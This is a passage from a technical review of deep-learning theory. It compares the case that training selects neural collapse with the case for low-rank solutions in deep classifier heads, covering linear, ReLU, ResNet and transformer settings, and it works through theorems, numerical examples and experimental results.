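Their first theorem states that no neural-collapse solution is a global minimum above the thresholds just derived. The proof shows that, at the same margin, the pairs have a smaller penalty than the simplex. They also have a smaller cross-entropy, because each example's margin over its partner class is twice its margin over the other classes. With ten classes and a margin of 5, the cross-entropy is 0.059 for the simplex and 0.053 for the pairs. The pairs have a lower total loss at every scale, including the best scale for the simplex, so the result holds for any strength of weight decay.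 Súkeník and colleagues had earlier found that neural collapse is not optimal in ReLU heads with squared-error loss, and had suggested that the Schatten identity was the reason.

The theorem contradicts Dang and colleagues (2023), who stated that the global minimum in nearly the same model is a simplex. Garrod and Keating trace the conflict to one step of that proof. Dang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the loss in terms of the singular values of the feature matrix, minimise the bound over all possible singular values, and show that only a simplex solution can attain the bound. However, a simplex has K-1 equal singular values and one that is zero, so it cannot reach the minimum if the bound is smallest at other values. The step fails because the singular values of the pairs give a smaller bound than those of the simplex. The step works when L is 1, where an earlier proof by Zhu and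 colleagues writes the bound in terms of the total norm, which can take any value for a simplex solution.

The second theorem covers any two logit matrices of different rank, as long as the one with lower rank labels every example correctly. Once the head has enough layers, the lower-rank matrix at its best scale has a smaller loss than the other at its best scale, unless weight decay is so strong that zero is the best scale for both. The proof scales up the lower-rank matrix until each of its gaps is larger than the corresponding gap in the other matrix. The factor needed doesn't depend on depth, so in a deep enough head it adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the difference in rank determines which penalty is larger. Since the polygon labels every example correctly with rank 2, any fixed arrangement of higher rank eventually has a larger loss than the polygon as depth grows, with both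 at their best scales.

The number of layers needed depends on the two matrices, so this theorem does not describe the best solution at any given depth. The third theorem describes the global minimum as L grows, which depends on how λ changes with L. In a deep head, a logit matrix of rank r has a penalty of roughly (λ/2)(L+1)r, while logits of zero have no penalty and a cross-entropy of log K. If λ stays fixed, or shrinks more slowly than 1/L, the penalty eventually exceeds log K for every useful solution, and the logits at the global minimum collapse to zero. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, for example, the polygon has a higher total loss than zero logits beyond about 220 layers.

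If λ shrinks faster than 1/L, the global minimum labels every example correctly once the head is deep enough. Garrod and Keating prove that, after the logit matrix is divided by its norm, all but at most q of its singular values are zero or shrink at least exponentially with L. Here q is the smallest rank that can label all the classes correctly, which is 2 for three or more classes.

The global minimum is therefore close to a matrix of rank 2, though its exact rank may be higher. By a rough estimate from the proof, the bound for ten classes takes effect once the head has about 68 matrices. From that depth on, every singular value of Z after the second is less than 0.0001 of the norm of Z. This is a worst-case guarantee, and low-rank solutions already do better at much smaller depths in the table. For heads of a few layers, however, the first theorem and direct comparisons like those above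 show that the simplex is not the best solution but don't identify the best one.

### The same result without weight decay

These theorems leave open whether cross-entropy training would favour low rank without weight decay. Garrod and colleagues remove the penalty and use Lyu and Li's result that the direction of the weights can converge only to a KKT point of the max-margin problem. By the Schatten identity, the global solution of that problem is the logit matrix with the smallest sum of σ_i^p among those with a margin of at least 1. The table above compares three candidates for this problem. Garrod and colleagues prove that neural collapse is not the global optimum when L is 2 and K is at least 6, or when L is at least 3 and K is at least 4. These thresholds are the same as with weight decay, so depth is enough to make the simplex suboptimal without an explicit penalty.

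They explain the effect by following the norm through the layers. Balancedness gives all the matrices the same singular values in the limit. Scale every matrix to a Frobenius norm of 1, and suppose that each has r equal singular values. Each singular value is then 1/√r, and after L+1 multiplications the product has norm r^(-L/2). For neural collapse r is K-1, so the ratio of its logit norm to that of a solution of rank r is

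(r / (K-1))^(L/2)

For weights of the same size, the ratio of the simplex's logit-matrix norm to the polygon's shrinks exponentially with depth. With ten classes and L = 10, the polygon's norm is about 1,850 times larger. The polygon needs about 12 times as much norm as the simplex for the same margin, so its margin is about 150 times larger. When L = 3, the polygon's norm is only 9.5 times larger, less than the factor of 12 it needs, so the simplex has the larger margin.

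This argument compares solutions whose singular values are all equal, and it doesn't identify the best solution. Garrod and colleagues do identify it in the limit of infinite depth, within a restricted family. For large L, each σ^p is approximately 1 + p log σ, so the quantity to minimise is approximately

rank of Z + p × (log σ_1 + log σ_2 + ...)

The rank dominates, and the smallest rank that satisfies the margin condition is 2. Among matrices of rank 2, the best one has the smallest product σ_1σ_2. The theorem states that the best one is the regular polygon, provided that Z meets three restrictions:

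- All examples of a class have the same logits.
- The K-by-K matrix with one logit column per class is positive semi-definite. It then has the form X^T X, so the vector that scores a class is also the vector that represents its examples.
- The K columns of X have the same length, so the classes lie on a circle.

The rest of the proof is plane geometry. If the smallest angle between two neighbours on the circle is δ, the margin condition requires a squared radius of at least 1/(1 - cos δ). A larger δ allows a smaller circle, and the proof shows that σ_1σ_2 always falls as δ grows. The angle δ is largest, at 360/K degrees, when the classes are evenly spaced.

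The second and third restrictions only determine the shape and are not used in the argument that the rank falls to 2. The theorem therefore does not rule out a rank-2 matrix outside this family with a smaller product than the polygon. The theorem also applies only when p log σ is small. For a hundred classes log σ is about 10, so the approximation is good only when L is well above 20.

### The link to softmax codes

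The polygon had already appeared in work by Jiang and colleagues on heads with L = 1 whose layer is narrower than K-1, too narrow for the simplex. The best solution there is the softmax code for the available number of dimensions, which in two dimensions is the polygon. A deep head of full width has room for the simplex, yet at infinite depth the optimal solution in the restricted family is the same polygon that a width of 2 would force.

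Garrod and colleagues propose that, more generally, the low-rank optimum of a deep head is a softmax code of some rank between 2 and K-2. So far they have proved this only for rank 2 at infinite depth, under the three restrictions. For finite depth they have experiments with the model itself. In runs with L = 10 that reached rank 2, the angles between neighbouring classes were close to 360/K degrees. In runs with L = 4, a head at least K wide that converged to rank r had nearly the same normalised margin as a head with L = 1 and width r, for several values of K and r. All these runs used light weight decay for the first 200,000 epochs to speed up convergence, then none for another 100,000. Different arrangements can have equal margins, so the second result is weaker evidence than the measured angles.

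There is also a partial theoretical reason to expect softmax codes at finite depth. Take K vectors of length 1 in r dimensions, and suppose that the matrix of their inner products has r equal singular values. The singular values add up to K, because each vector has length 1, so each is K/r. If the margin of this matrix is m, scaling it to a margin of 1 gives a sum of

r × (K / (r m))^p

For a given rank, the arrangement of this kind with the largest m has the smallest penalty. This criterion is closely related to the definition of a softmax code, which uses the distance to a convex hull instead of the smallest gap. Depth then determines the rank, because a higher rank allows a larger m but raises the penalty through the factor r^(1-p), which matters more as p falls. The argument doesn't cover arrangements with unequal singular values, and Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis list the extension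 of their theorem to finite depth as future work.

### Larger logits in place of wider angles

Neural collapse gives the widest possible angles between the classes, while low-rank solutions have narrower angles but longer logit vectors. Garrod and colleagues illustrate this with four classes and L = 3, with every matrix scaled to norm 1. Under neural collapse, the four logit vectors are 109.5 degrees apart and have length 0.096. In the paired solution, the nearest vectors are only 90 degrees apart but have length 0.177. The paired solution has a larger distance between the closest two logit vectors (0.25 versus 0.157) and a larger margin (0.125 versus 0.111).

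Enlarging the margin by making the logit vector longer pushes the softmax probabilities towards 0 and 1, which lowers the loss on correctly classified examples but changes no predictions. Garrod and colleagues therefore describe low-rank solutions as trading discrimination between classes for confidence. In the ten-class example at a margin of 1, the logit vector of a training example has length 0.95 under neural collapse and 11.7 in the polygon, so a disturbance that moves the logits by a fixed fraction of their length can change the predicted label much more easily in the polygon. Garrod and colleagues suggest that low-rank solutions may overfit more and generalise worse, but only experiments on real networks can settle this.

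### Neural collapse remains a local optimum

These results compare the objective's value at different solutions, and gradient descent does not necessarily find the solution with the lowest value. With L = 1, according to Garrod and colleagues, Ji and colleagues showed that neural collapse is the only global optimum of the max-margin problem and that all other critical points are saddles, so training could not easily get stuck at any other solution. For the depths and numbers of classes in their theorem, Garrod and colleagues prove that neural collapse is no longer the global optimum but is still a local one. Any small change to the weights that keeps all the gaps at 1 or more either leaves the logits unchanged or raises the sum of squares. With weight decay, Garrod and Keating prove the slightly weaker result that, when λ is small enough, there are neural-collapse solutions where the gradient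 is zero and no direction curves downwards. Each is therefore either a local minimum or a saddle with flat directions.

A straight path from the simplex to the pairs shows how a solution can be locally optimal and still expensive. Mix the two ten-class logit matrices in proportions 1-s and s. Every mixture has a margin of at least 1, and has five singular values of 1+s and four of 1-s. Its cost is therefore proportional to

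5(1+s)^p + 4(1-s)^p

When L is 1, this quantity equals 9 + s and rises all the way from the simplex to the pairs. When L is 3, it rises from 9 to 9.06 at s = 0.22 and then falls to 7.07 at the pairs. When L is 10, it peaks at only 9.01. For any even number of classes, it rises at first because the number of directions in the simplex that have to grow is one more than the number that can shrink.

The barrier along this path is less than one per cent of the cost, and it gets lower as the head gets deeper. But gradient flow that starts with large weights, close enough to the simplex direction, will not cross it, and no theorem about the global optimum rules this out. Which side a network ends up on depends on its initial weights and the width of its layers.

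## Low-rank solutions in networks with ReLU layers

The results so far apply to heads without ReLUs. With a ReLU between two layers, the singular values of the logit matrix no longer determine the smallest sum of squared weights, and low-rank weights in the early layers no longer guarantee low-rank features later on. But a ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged, so a hidden layer whose features are all non-negative behaves like a linear layer. To extend the low-rank results to ReLU networks, theorists therefore look for arrangements of the classes that have low rank and no negative entries. Such arrangements exist, but they require a larger sum of squared weights than the best ones in a linear head.

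### Two classes and many layers

*Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) studies fully connected ReLU networks with one output, trained on two classes with either the logistic loss, which is the two-class form of cross-entropy, or the exponential loss. The paper measures the rank of each weight matrix by its stable rank, the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm. If a matrix has r nonzero singular values, all equal, its stable rank is r.

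Suppose some network with k layers gives every training example a margin of at least 1, that each of its layers has a Frobenius norm of at most B, and that at least one input has length 1 or less. Now take a deeper network, with k' layers and at least the same width, at the global optimum of its max-margin problem. Timor and colleagues prove that the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm, averaged over the layers by the harmonic mean, is at most

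√2 × (B/√2)^(k/k') × √((k'+1)/k')

If B is 10 and k is 3, the bound is about 1.75 for a network of 30 layers and 1.44 for one of 300. As the depth grows, the bound approaches √2, which corresponds to a stable rank of 2.

The proof builds a deep network from the shallow one by adding narrow layers at the end that pass the score along. A single ReLU neuron would lose negative scores, so each added layer has two neurons, one for the score and one for its negative. In the example with 30 layers, multiplying the weights of the three original layers by 0.172 shrinks the score by a factor of about 197, and the 27 added layers restore it by multiplying it by 1.216 each. Each added layer has a norm of 1.216 × √2, or 1.72. The first two original layers have norms of at most 1.72, but the third can exceed this because it now has to output two numbers. The root-mean-square norm per layer is at most 1.75,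 compared with up to 10 in the shallow network.

The optimal deep network's total norm is no larger than this one's, and its layers all have the same Frobenius norm, so each layer's is at most 1.75. The network has to map an input of length at most 1 to a score of size at least 1. Each layer lengthens a vector by at most its spectral norm, and a ReLU never lengthens it, so the product of the spectral norms is at least 1. Their average is therefore also at least 1, and since the Frobenius norms are at most 1.75, the layers must have low stable rank on average.

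Because the bound applies to an average over layers, some layers can still have high rank. If 18 of the 30 layers had rank one, the other 12 could have any rank without violating the bound. Stable rank also gives little weight to weak directions, which may be the ones that distinguish the classes. A matrix with one singular value of 100 and nine of 1 has rank 10 but a stable rank of 1.001.

The theorem is also uninformative about neural collapse, because with two classes the simplex already has the minimum rank of 1. However, the same construction seems to work for more classes. K classes can be placed at different points on the quarter circle in the plane where both coordinates are non-negative. Layers with two ReLU neurons can then pass the points along unchanged, and a last layer that scores each class by the inner product with its own point labels them all correctly. If a shallow network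 can send the classes to such points, the rest of the proof holds with small changes. At the global optimum of a deep enough ReLU network, the harmonic mean of the ratios would then be at most about √2 for any number of classes.

These results concern the global optimum, whereas Lyu and Li's theorem shows only that gradient flow converges to a KKT point. Timor and colleagues also prove that small ReLU networks trained with squared-error loss need not reach low rank.

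### Ten classes as the edges of a graph

Súkeník and colleagues gave the first proof that neural collapse is not optimal in a deep ReLU head when there are many classes. They use the unconstrained features model with squared-error loss and weight decay. The targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so a perfect fit needs a logit matrix of rank K. Low-rank logits can fit the labels under cross-entropy but not under this loss, so any reduction in rank has to come from the layers before the last ReLU.

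Their solution uses a graph. For ten classes, the graph has five vertices, A to E, with an edge between every pair. Each of the ten edges represents one class, as in the labelling by pairs of letters used earlier for linear heads. The intermediate layers have one kind of neuron per vertex, which is active on the four classes whose edges contain that vertex. Class AB therefore has the feature vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), up to scale. These features have rank 5 and no negative entries, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.

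The last hidden layer has one kind of neuron per edge. The neuron for AB has weight -1 on the vertices A and B and +1 on the other three, and its input on a class is the sum of the weights at the two ends of that class's edge. This is -2 on the class AB, 0 on the six classes that share one vertex with AB, and 2 on CD, CE and DE. The ReLU changes only the entries for each neuron's own class, from -2 to 0. Before the ReLU, the singular values of the class-mean matrix are 6 (four times), 4 (once) and 0 (five times), up to a common factor. After it, they are 6 (once), 4 (four times) and 2 (five times), so the rank rises from 5 to 10 and the last weight matrix can fit the targets.

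With K = r(r-1)/2 classes, the low-rank solution has intermediate rank r, or roughly √(2K). For 990 classes, this rank is 45, whereas neural collapse with perpendicular class means has rank 990 in every layer.

Súkeník and colleagues prove that the graph solution has a lower loss than neural collapse if L is 3 and there are at least ten classes, or if L is at least 4 and there are at least six, provided every layer has a width of at least K. The result holds for any positive strength of weight decay. As the number of classes grows, the ratio of the two losses is at most of order

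K^((3-L)/(2(L+1)))

as long as the loss of neural collapse stays below 0.499. (A network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 0.5, so the condition excludes weight decay so strong that fitting the labels hardly pays.) The exponent is 0 when L is 3, -0.1 when L is 4 and about -0.32 when L is 10. A hundredfold increase in the number of classes therefore lowers the bound by a factor of 1.6 when L is 4 and 4.3 when L is 10.

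The theorem compares two solutions but does not identify the best one. Súkeník and colleagues also trained the model by gradient descent with L = 4 and ten classes, and the final loss was below that of neural collapse and close to that of the graph solution. The intermediate layers had ranks between 5 and 8, and a few runs reproduced the graph structure. Their other runs suggest that neural collapse stops being optimal at seven classes when L = 3 and at three classes when L ≥ 4. Earlier proofs show that neural collapse is optimal when L = 2 or when there are two classes.

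Súkeník and colleagues prove that one part of neural collapse remains optimal at every depth: at any global optimum, all examples of a class have the same feature vector in the last hidden layer. Once the weights are fixed, each example's features solve a separate problem, which is identical for all examples of the class. If two of them had different solutions, one could build two optimal networks with the same weights whose last-layer features differ for a single class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the last weight matrix would have to be zero in both, which leads to a contradiction. For the earlier layers, they prove only an approximate version, with a smoothed ReLU. This kind of collapse fits well with low rank because it reduces the number of distinct columns in a feature matrix from nK to K. Low rank conflicts only with the simplex or orthogonal arrangement of the class means.

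### The cross-entropy version

Under cross-entropy the logits can also have low rank, and Garrod and Keating reuse their paired solution. If the hidden layers had the same pattern, a ReLU would set its entries of -1 to 0, so Garrod and Keating add 1 to every entry. The features are then 2 for the class itself, 0 for its partner and 1 for the others, and every ReLU leaves them unchanged. Adding 1 introduces one new direction, shared by all classes, which raises the rank of the features from K/2 to K/2 + 1. The last weight matrix removes this direction, so the logits again have rank K/2.

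Each hidden weight matrix must carry the extra direction with a singular value as large as the others, which cancels much of the saving. The inequality in the proof gives the ratio of the weight penalty to that of neural collapse at the same logit scale. For ten classes, the saving compares with that of the linear head as follows.

| L | Saving without ReLUs | Saving with ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | at least 3% |
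| 10 | 37% | at least 18% |

Garrod and Keating conclude that neural collapse is not a global optimum if L is 4 and there are at least 16 classes, or if L is at least 5 and there are at least ten. The same inequality holds for six classes when L is 10, but never holds when L is 3. These thresholds are higher than those for linear heads, but they depend on this particular construction, and better constructions may exist.

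The theorem assumes that no ReLU lowers the ratio of the size of the class means' average to the size of the simplex they form around it (Assumption 1). Garrod and Keating count a layer as collapsed if its class means form a simplex after their average is subtracted, however large that average is. If the average is very large, the class means are nearly identical and the layer is close to rank one, so a deep head can carry it with a small regularization penalty. Without Assumption 1, the ReLUs could then shrink the average relative to the simplex, the head could recover the class differences later, and neural collapse might incur a smaller penalty than it does in a linear head.

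With this assumption, there is a short proof that neural collapse needs weights with at least as large a norm as in a linear head. A ReLU never increases the Frobenius norm of a matrix, so if the average's share of the norm doesn't shrink, the ReLU cannot make the simplex part grow. All of its growth must therefore come from the weights, as it does without ReLUs. Garrod and Keating found that the assumption held in their experiments and think the properties of ReLU probably guarantee it, but they don't prove this. Súkeník and colleagues did not need such an assumption, because the average of perpendicular class means of equal length has a fixed relative size.

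### Two-layer networks on nearly orthogonal data

The theorems for deep heads compare solutions without showing that training finds the better one. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) show where gradient flow ends for a much simpler network in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*. The network has two layers and one output, and only the first layer is trained. Its activation is the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant γ between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero. The task has two classes, and the loss is logistic or exponential.

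The inputs must be nearly perpendicular to one another. If all N inputs have the same length, the absolute cosine between any two of them can be at most γ³/(3N). With 100 examples and γ = 0.5, this limit is about 0.0004. Random directions in d dimensions typically have cosines of about 1/√d, so random inputs would need several million dimensions to meet this limit.

Under this condition, Frei and colleagues prove that the first-layer weight matrix has rank at most 2 at every KKT point. At such a point, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the neuron's response to an example depends almost entirely on that example's own term in the sum. This term has the sign of the example's label times the neuron's output weight, and it is never zero because the activation is a leaky ReLU. All neurons with a positive output weight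 therefore respond to the data with the same pattern of signs, so their weight vectors are identical. The same is true of neurons with a negative output weight, so the matrix has at most two distinct rows.

The KKT point is also unique and globally optimal, so gradient flow must converge to it once the loss is low enough for Lyu and Li's theorem to apply. But the resulting classifier has a linear decision boundary, so the network gains little from its nonlinearity in this setting.

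Frei and colleagues show that, with a smoothed leaky ReLU, a single step of ordinary gradient descent from small random weights reduces the stable rank to a constant that depends on neither the width nor the number of examples. Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, remove the smoothing and analyze training over unlimited time. With leaky ReLU, the neurons with positive output weights and those with negative output weights each form a matrix whose stable rank tends to 1, with an error that falls like 1/log t in the number of steps t. With the ordinary ReLU, they prove only that the stable rank stays below a constant, which is about 2 when the inputs are exactly perpendicular.

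A rough count explains the 2. A ReLU neuron learns only from the examples that activate it, and when the inputs are perpendicular, its initial weights determine which examples in its class do. About half the entries of the neuron-by-example matrix are then nonzero, in a random pattern. The squared Frobenius norm of such a matrix is about twice its squared spectral norm. But its rank can be as high as the number of examples in the class, so a stable rank of about 2 reflects one dominant direction and many weaker ones. The theorem for ordinary ReLU is therefore a much weaker statement about rank than the theorem for leaky ReLU.

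### A rank for nonlinear functions

In a ReLU network the rank can fall in one layer and rise again in the next, so the rank of a single matrix may not reveal the narrowest point. In 2023 Jacot proposed the bottleneck rank, a measure for the whole function. It is the smallest number m for which the function can be written as a piecewise linear map from the input to m numbers, followed by another from those numbers to the output. The triangular-graph head passes its input through five numbers, so its bottleneck rank is at most 5, although its logits have rank 10.

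Jacot showed that bottleneck rank plays a role in deep nonlinear networks similar to that of ordinary rank in deep linear ones. As depth grows, the smallest sum of squared weights a network needs to represent a function, divided by the depth, approaches a value between the largest rank of the function's Jacobian (the matrix of its partial derivatives at a point) and the function's bottleneck rank.

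One-dimensional features with bias terms can separate any number of classes, so a classifier that labels the whole training set correctly can have a bottleneck rank of 1. Súkeník and colleagues point out that earlier results of this kind, including those for infinite depth, cannot show whether neural collapse is optimal in a given network.

### The missing theorem

The results differ in several ways, and none covers gradient descent on cross-entropy in a deep ReLU network with many classes.

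| Result | Loss | Classes | Low-rank matrix | What the theorem describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timor and colleagues | Logistic or exponential | 2 | Weights, averaged over layers | Global max-margin optimum, deep network |
| Súkeník and colleagues | Squared error, weight decay | 6 or more | Intermediate features and weights | A solution better than neural collapse |
| Garrod and Keating | Cross-entropy, weight decay | 10 or more | Features, weights and logits | A solution better than neural collapse |
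| Frei and colleagues | Logistic or exponential | 2 | First-layer weights | Limit of gradient flow, two layers |
| Kou and colleagues | Logistic | 2 | First-layer weights | Gradient descent, two layers |

Work from 2026 has not filled the gap. Garrod and colleagues prove their theorems only for heads without ReLUs and leave other activations to future work. Exact results for ReLU classifiers are still limited to tiny networks. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) gives the direction to which gradient descent converges for two hidden neurons and three training examples, and the proof requires suitable initial weights.

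The closest result for many classes points towards neural collapse. In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) study two-layer ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay. They assume that inputs have positive inner products within a class and negative ones between classes, and that the initial weights are small and balanced between the layers. Under some further conditions on the data and initial weights, gradient flow takes all the features of a class to a single direction, and the directions of different classes are perpendicular. With K classes, the features therefore have rank K and the logits rank K-1. This doesn't contradict the first view, which predicts lower ranks only for deeper heads. The two views make different predictions for ReLU networks with several hidden layers and at least four classes, where there is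 no theorem about the end point of training.

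## The view that training selects neural collapse

The case for rank K-1 began with experiments in which Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse in ordinary image classifiers. The best of the later explanations cover networks with a single weight matrix after the features and very deep networks with skip connections.

### The experimental record

Papyan and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet, so the number of classes ranged from 10 to 1,000 and the neural-collapse rank from 9 to 999. They followed several quantities after the training error had reached zero:

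- the spread of the features within each class, relative to the spread between classes
- the variation in the lengths of the class means, after subtraction of their overall average
- the standard deviation of the cosines between class means
- the average distance of those cosines from -1/(K-1), the value for a simplex
- the mismatch between the last weight matrix and the class means
- the share of images that the network and the nearest-class-mean rule label differently

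These quantities generally kept falling towards zero, although the training error had nothing left to gain.

None of them measures rank, and with many classes the average distance of the cosines from the simplex value hardly depends on it. If the class means formed opposite pairs, which have rank K/2, this distance would be 0.20 for ten classes, 0.02 for a hundred and 0.002 for a thousand. It shrinks because, with many classes, nearly all the cosines would be 0 and the simplex value is close to 0. The standard deviation of the cosines is more sensitive, at 0.31, 0.10 and 0.03. A small average distance is therefore strong evidence against opposite pairs on CIFAR-10 but weak evidence on ImageNet.

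This evidence also covers only training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran found that the features of held-out images did not collapse in the same way.

Collapse also depends on the optimiser and on weight decay. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained two small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in about 3,900 runs, most of them 200 epochs long. The collapse measures came close to zero only with weight decay. With weight decay, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam approached neural collapse, but AdamW did not. In one comparison on Fashion-MNIST, the geometry's distance from a simplex fell by 63 per cent during training with SGD, 64 per cent with Adam and 32 per cent with AdamW.

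Zhao and colleagues trace part of the difference to the sum of the K rows of the last weight matrix, which must be zero under neural collapse. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the softmax output, so the cross-entropy gradient never changes this sum. Under SGD, only weight decay shrinks it, and it does so exponentially. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, plain SGD halves the sum in about 14,000 steps. Momentum of 0.9 shortens this to about 1,400 if the penalty is part of the gradient.

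Adam rescales every entry of the gradient separately, so the entries in a column may no longer sum to zero. In the extreme case, the optimiser keeps only the signs. A gradient column of (-0.9, 0.5, 0.4) adds up to 0, but its signs add up to 1, so each step can push the sum of the weight column away from zero. For sign descent in the unconstrained features model, Zhao and colleagues prove that this sum tends to a positive constant when weight decay is applied separately from the gradient, as in AdamW. When the decay is part of the gradient, as in Adam, the sum rises at first and then vanishes if the learning rate falls to zero. A nonzero sum can raise the rank of the last weight matrix from K-1 to K, but it adds the same amount to every logit and so affects neither the loss nor the predictions. AdamW's larger deviations from the angles that neural collapse predicts matter more for the question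 of rank.

Weight decay may speed up the collapse without being its cause. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, trained a ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without weight decay, and all their collapse measures fell throughout training. They plotted the results against log(log t), where t is training time, which suggests how slow the fall was. Zhao and colleagues accept that collapse may eventually occur without weight decay, and claim only that runs of practical length need weight decay to collapse.

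### One weight matrix after the features

Standard ResNets and DenseNets have one weight matrix after the body, so the matching unconstrained features model has L = 1. In this model the penalty on a logit matrix is its nuclear norm, which low rank by itself does not reduce. The simplex is optimal because none of its logit gaps is larger than necessary.

To see this, add up all the gaps between correct and wrong logits in the training set. On one example, the K-1 gaps add up to K times the difference between the correct logit and the average logit. Over the whole set, the total is K times the inner product of Z with the simplex matrix S, each of whose columns appears n times. The nonzero singular values of this repeated matrix all equal √n, so the inner product is at most √n times the nuclear norm of Z. There are nK(K-1) gaps, and the smallest cannot exceed the average. Since the nuclear norm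 is at most half the sum of the squared weights and features,

margin ≤ (‖W_1‖² + ‖H_1‖²) / (2(K-1)√n)

Ji and colleagues prove this bound and show that only neural collapse, with equal norms for the weights and the features, reaches it.

With ten classes, one example per class and a nuclear norm of 10, the simplex and the pairs both have an average gap of 1.11. In the simplex, every gap is 1.11. In the pairs, each class has a gap of 2 over its partner and 1 over the other eight classes, so the margin is only 1. The polygon wastes much more of its norm on gaps larger than the margin. When it is scaled to a margin of 1, the gap between opposite classes is 10.5.

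The bound shows which solution is best, but a KKT point need not be the best one. Ji and colleagues give a four-class example in which the features and the weights both form opposite pairs. The gradient at this KKT point is parallel to the weights, so a network that starts exactly there grows without changing direction. But some small rotations of the weights lower the loss at the same norm. Ji and colleagues prove that such rotations exist for every direction other than neural collapse, so all the other KKT points are saddles.

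They conclude that gradient flow finds only neural collapse. The step from saddles to convergence is not quite complete, because the standard theorems about escaping saddles apply to points at a finite distance, whereas here the weights grow without bound. A full proof of convergence exists only for special starting weights. Still, a saddle is a much weaker obstacle than a local optimum, because small disturbances in ordinary training would normally push the network off it.

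With weight decay, the L = 1 problem is to minimise the cross-entropy of Z plus λ times the nuclear norm of Z. Both terms are convex in Z, and neither changes if we rename the classes or reorder the examples within a class. Averaging any logit matrix over all these renamings and reorderings therefore does not increase the objective. The only matrices that this averaging leaves unchanged are multiples of the simplex, apart from a constant added to every logit, which does not affect the cross-entropy and which the penalty removes. For example, averaging the ten-class pairs gives a simplex with the same nuclear norm of 10 and a margin of 1.11 instead of 1.

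This argument depends on depth. When L is 3, the penalty is a nonconvex sum of square roots of singular values, and the same averaging raises it from 7.1 to 9.5.

Before Ji and colleagues removed the penalty, several groups had proved that neural collapse is the only global optimum. According to Ji and colleagues' review, Lu and Steinerberger fixed the lengths of the features in their proof, as did Wojtowytsch and E separately, while Fang and colleagues capped the total size of the feature matrix. Zhu and colleagues used a penalty instead in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, and found that all the other critical points are saddles here too. The L = 1 result therefore does not depend on how the proof controls the size of the features.

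### Residual networks and transformers

The strongest recent argument for rank K-1 concerns very deep networks, where the low-rank theorems might seem to apply most strongly. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that every global optimum of certain residual networks approaches neural collapse as the number of blocks, B, goes to infinity. A year earlier, the same three researchers showed that collapse is not optimal in deep plain ReLU heads, and Súkeník and Mondelli showed with two co-authors that gradient descent on wide networks can produce collapse.

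Each block of the network computes a correction from the current features, adds it to them, and passes the sum through LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a feature vector's d entries and rescales the vector to length √d. The main theorem assumes the following:

- The correction in each block is one weight matrix and a bias, followed by a ReLU. In a transformer, this applies to the feed-forward part of the block, and the attention part may have more matrices.
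- Weight decay has a fixed strength, whatever the depth, and leaves out the biases and the input layer.
- The loss is cross-entropy or squared error, and the classes are equally large.
- No two training inputs are identical. For transformers, identical contexts must have identical labels, which excludes ordinary next-word prediction.
- The features are wide enough. Four dimensions are enough for the ResNet construction, but a simplex under LayerNorm needs at least K.

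The proof splits the total loss into a part that depends only on the final features and the last weight matrix, and the penalty on the earlier blocks. Since LayerNorm fixes the lengths of the features, the first part is an unconstrained features model with L = 1, whose optimum is neural collapse. No network's total loss can be lower than the minimum of this first part. If some network reaches that minimum with almost no penalty on its earlier blocks, every global optimum must have a total loss close to that minimum, and therefore features close to a simplex.

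Súkeník and colleagues construct such a network. They choose a smooth path on the sphere from each training example's starting features to its corner of the simplex. A separate group of blocks moves each example along its path, with biases that keep the ReLU off for all other examples. Further blocks then draw each class together. If m blocks share a movement of fixed length, each needs weights of size about 1/m and adds about 1/m² to the weight penalty. The total penalty for the movement is therefore about 1/m, which is negligible with enough blocks.

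Multiplying a number by 10 shows the difference from a plain chain. The table gives the smallest sum of squared weights when all the layers or blocks are alike.

| Layers or blocks | Plain chain | Residual, one matrix per block | Residual, two matrices per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 0.67 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 105 | 0.054 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,005 | 0.0053 | 4.6 |

In the plain chain, every layer has to pass the number on, which takes a weight of at least 1 even if the layer changes almost nothing. Each layer needs that much weight for every direction it carries, about 9 in total for a ten-class simplex and about 2 for a polygon, so a deep enough chain favors low rank. A residual block passes its input on with weights of zero, so carrying nine directions takes no more weight than carrying two. LayerNorm removes the other advantage of low rank, since the network cannot use depth to lengthen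 its features.

The two sets of theorems are compatible because they describe different architectures. Súkeník and colleagues make the same point for free features, where adding skip connections to a deep head makes the optimum the L = 1 solution in the first layer followed by layers of zeros. It also follows that a ResNet body does not remove the bias toward low rank in a plain head placed on top of it. If that head has several weight matrices without skip connections, each should still incur a regularization penalty for every feature direction.

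The proof requires that the network can carry features forward without a weight penalty, and that the penalty for moving them to the simplex also vanishes. With two matrices per block, the second penalty does not vanish (see the last column of the table), because a correction that is the product of two small matrices is much smaller than either. For this design, Súkeník and colleagues prove the theorem only if weight decay on the blocks shrinks faster than 1/log B while the decay on the last matrix stays fixed.

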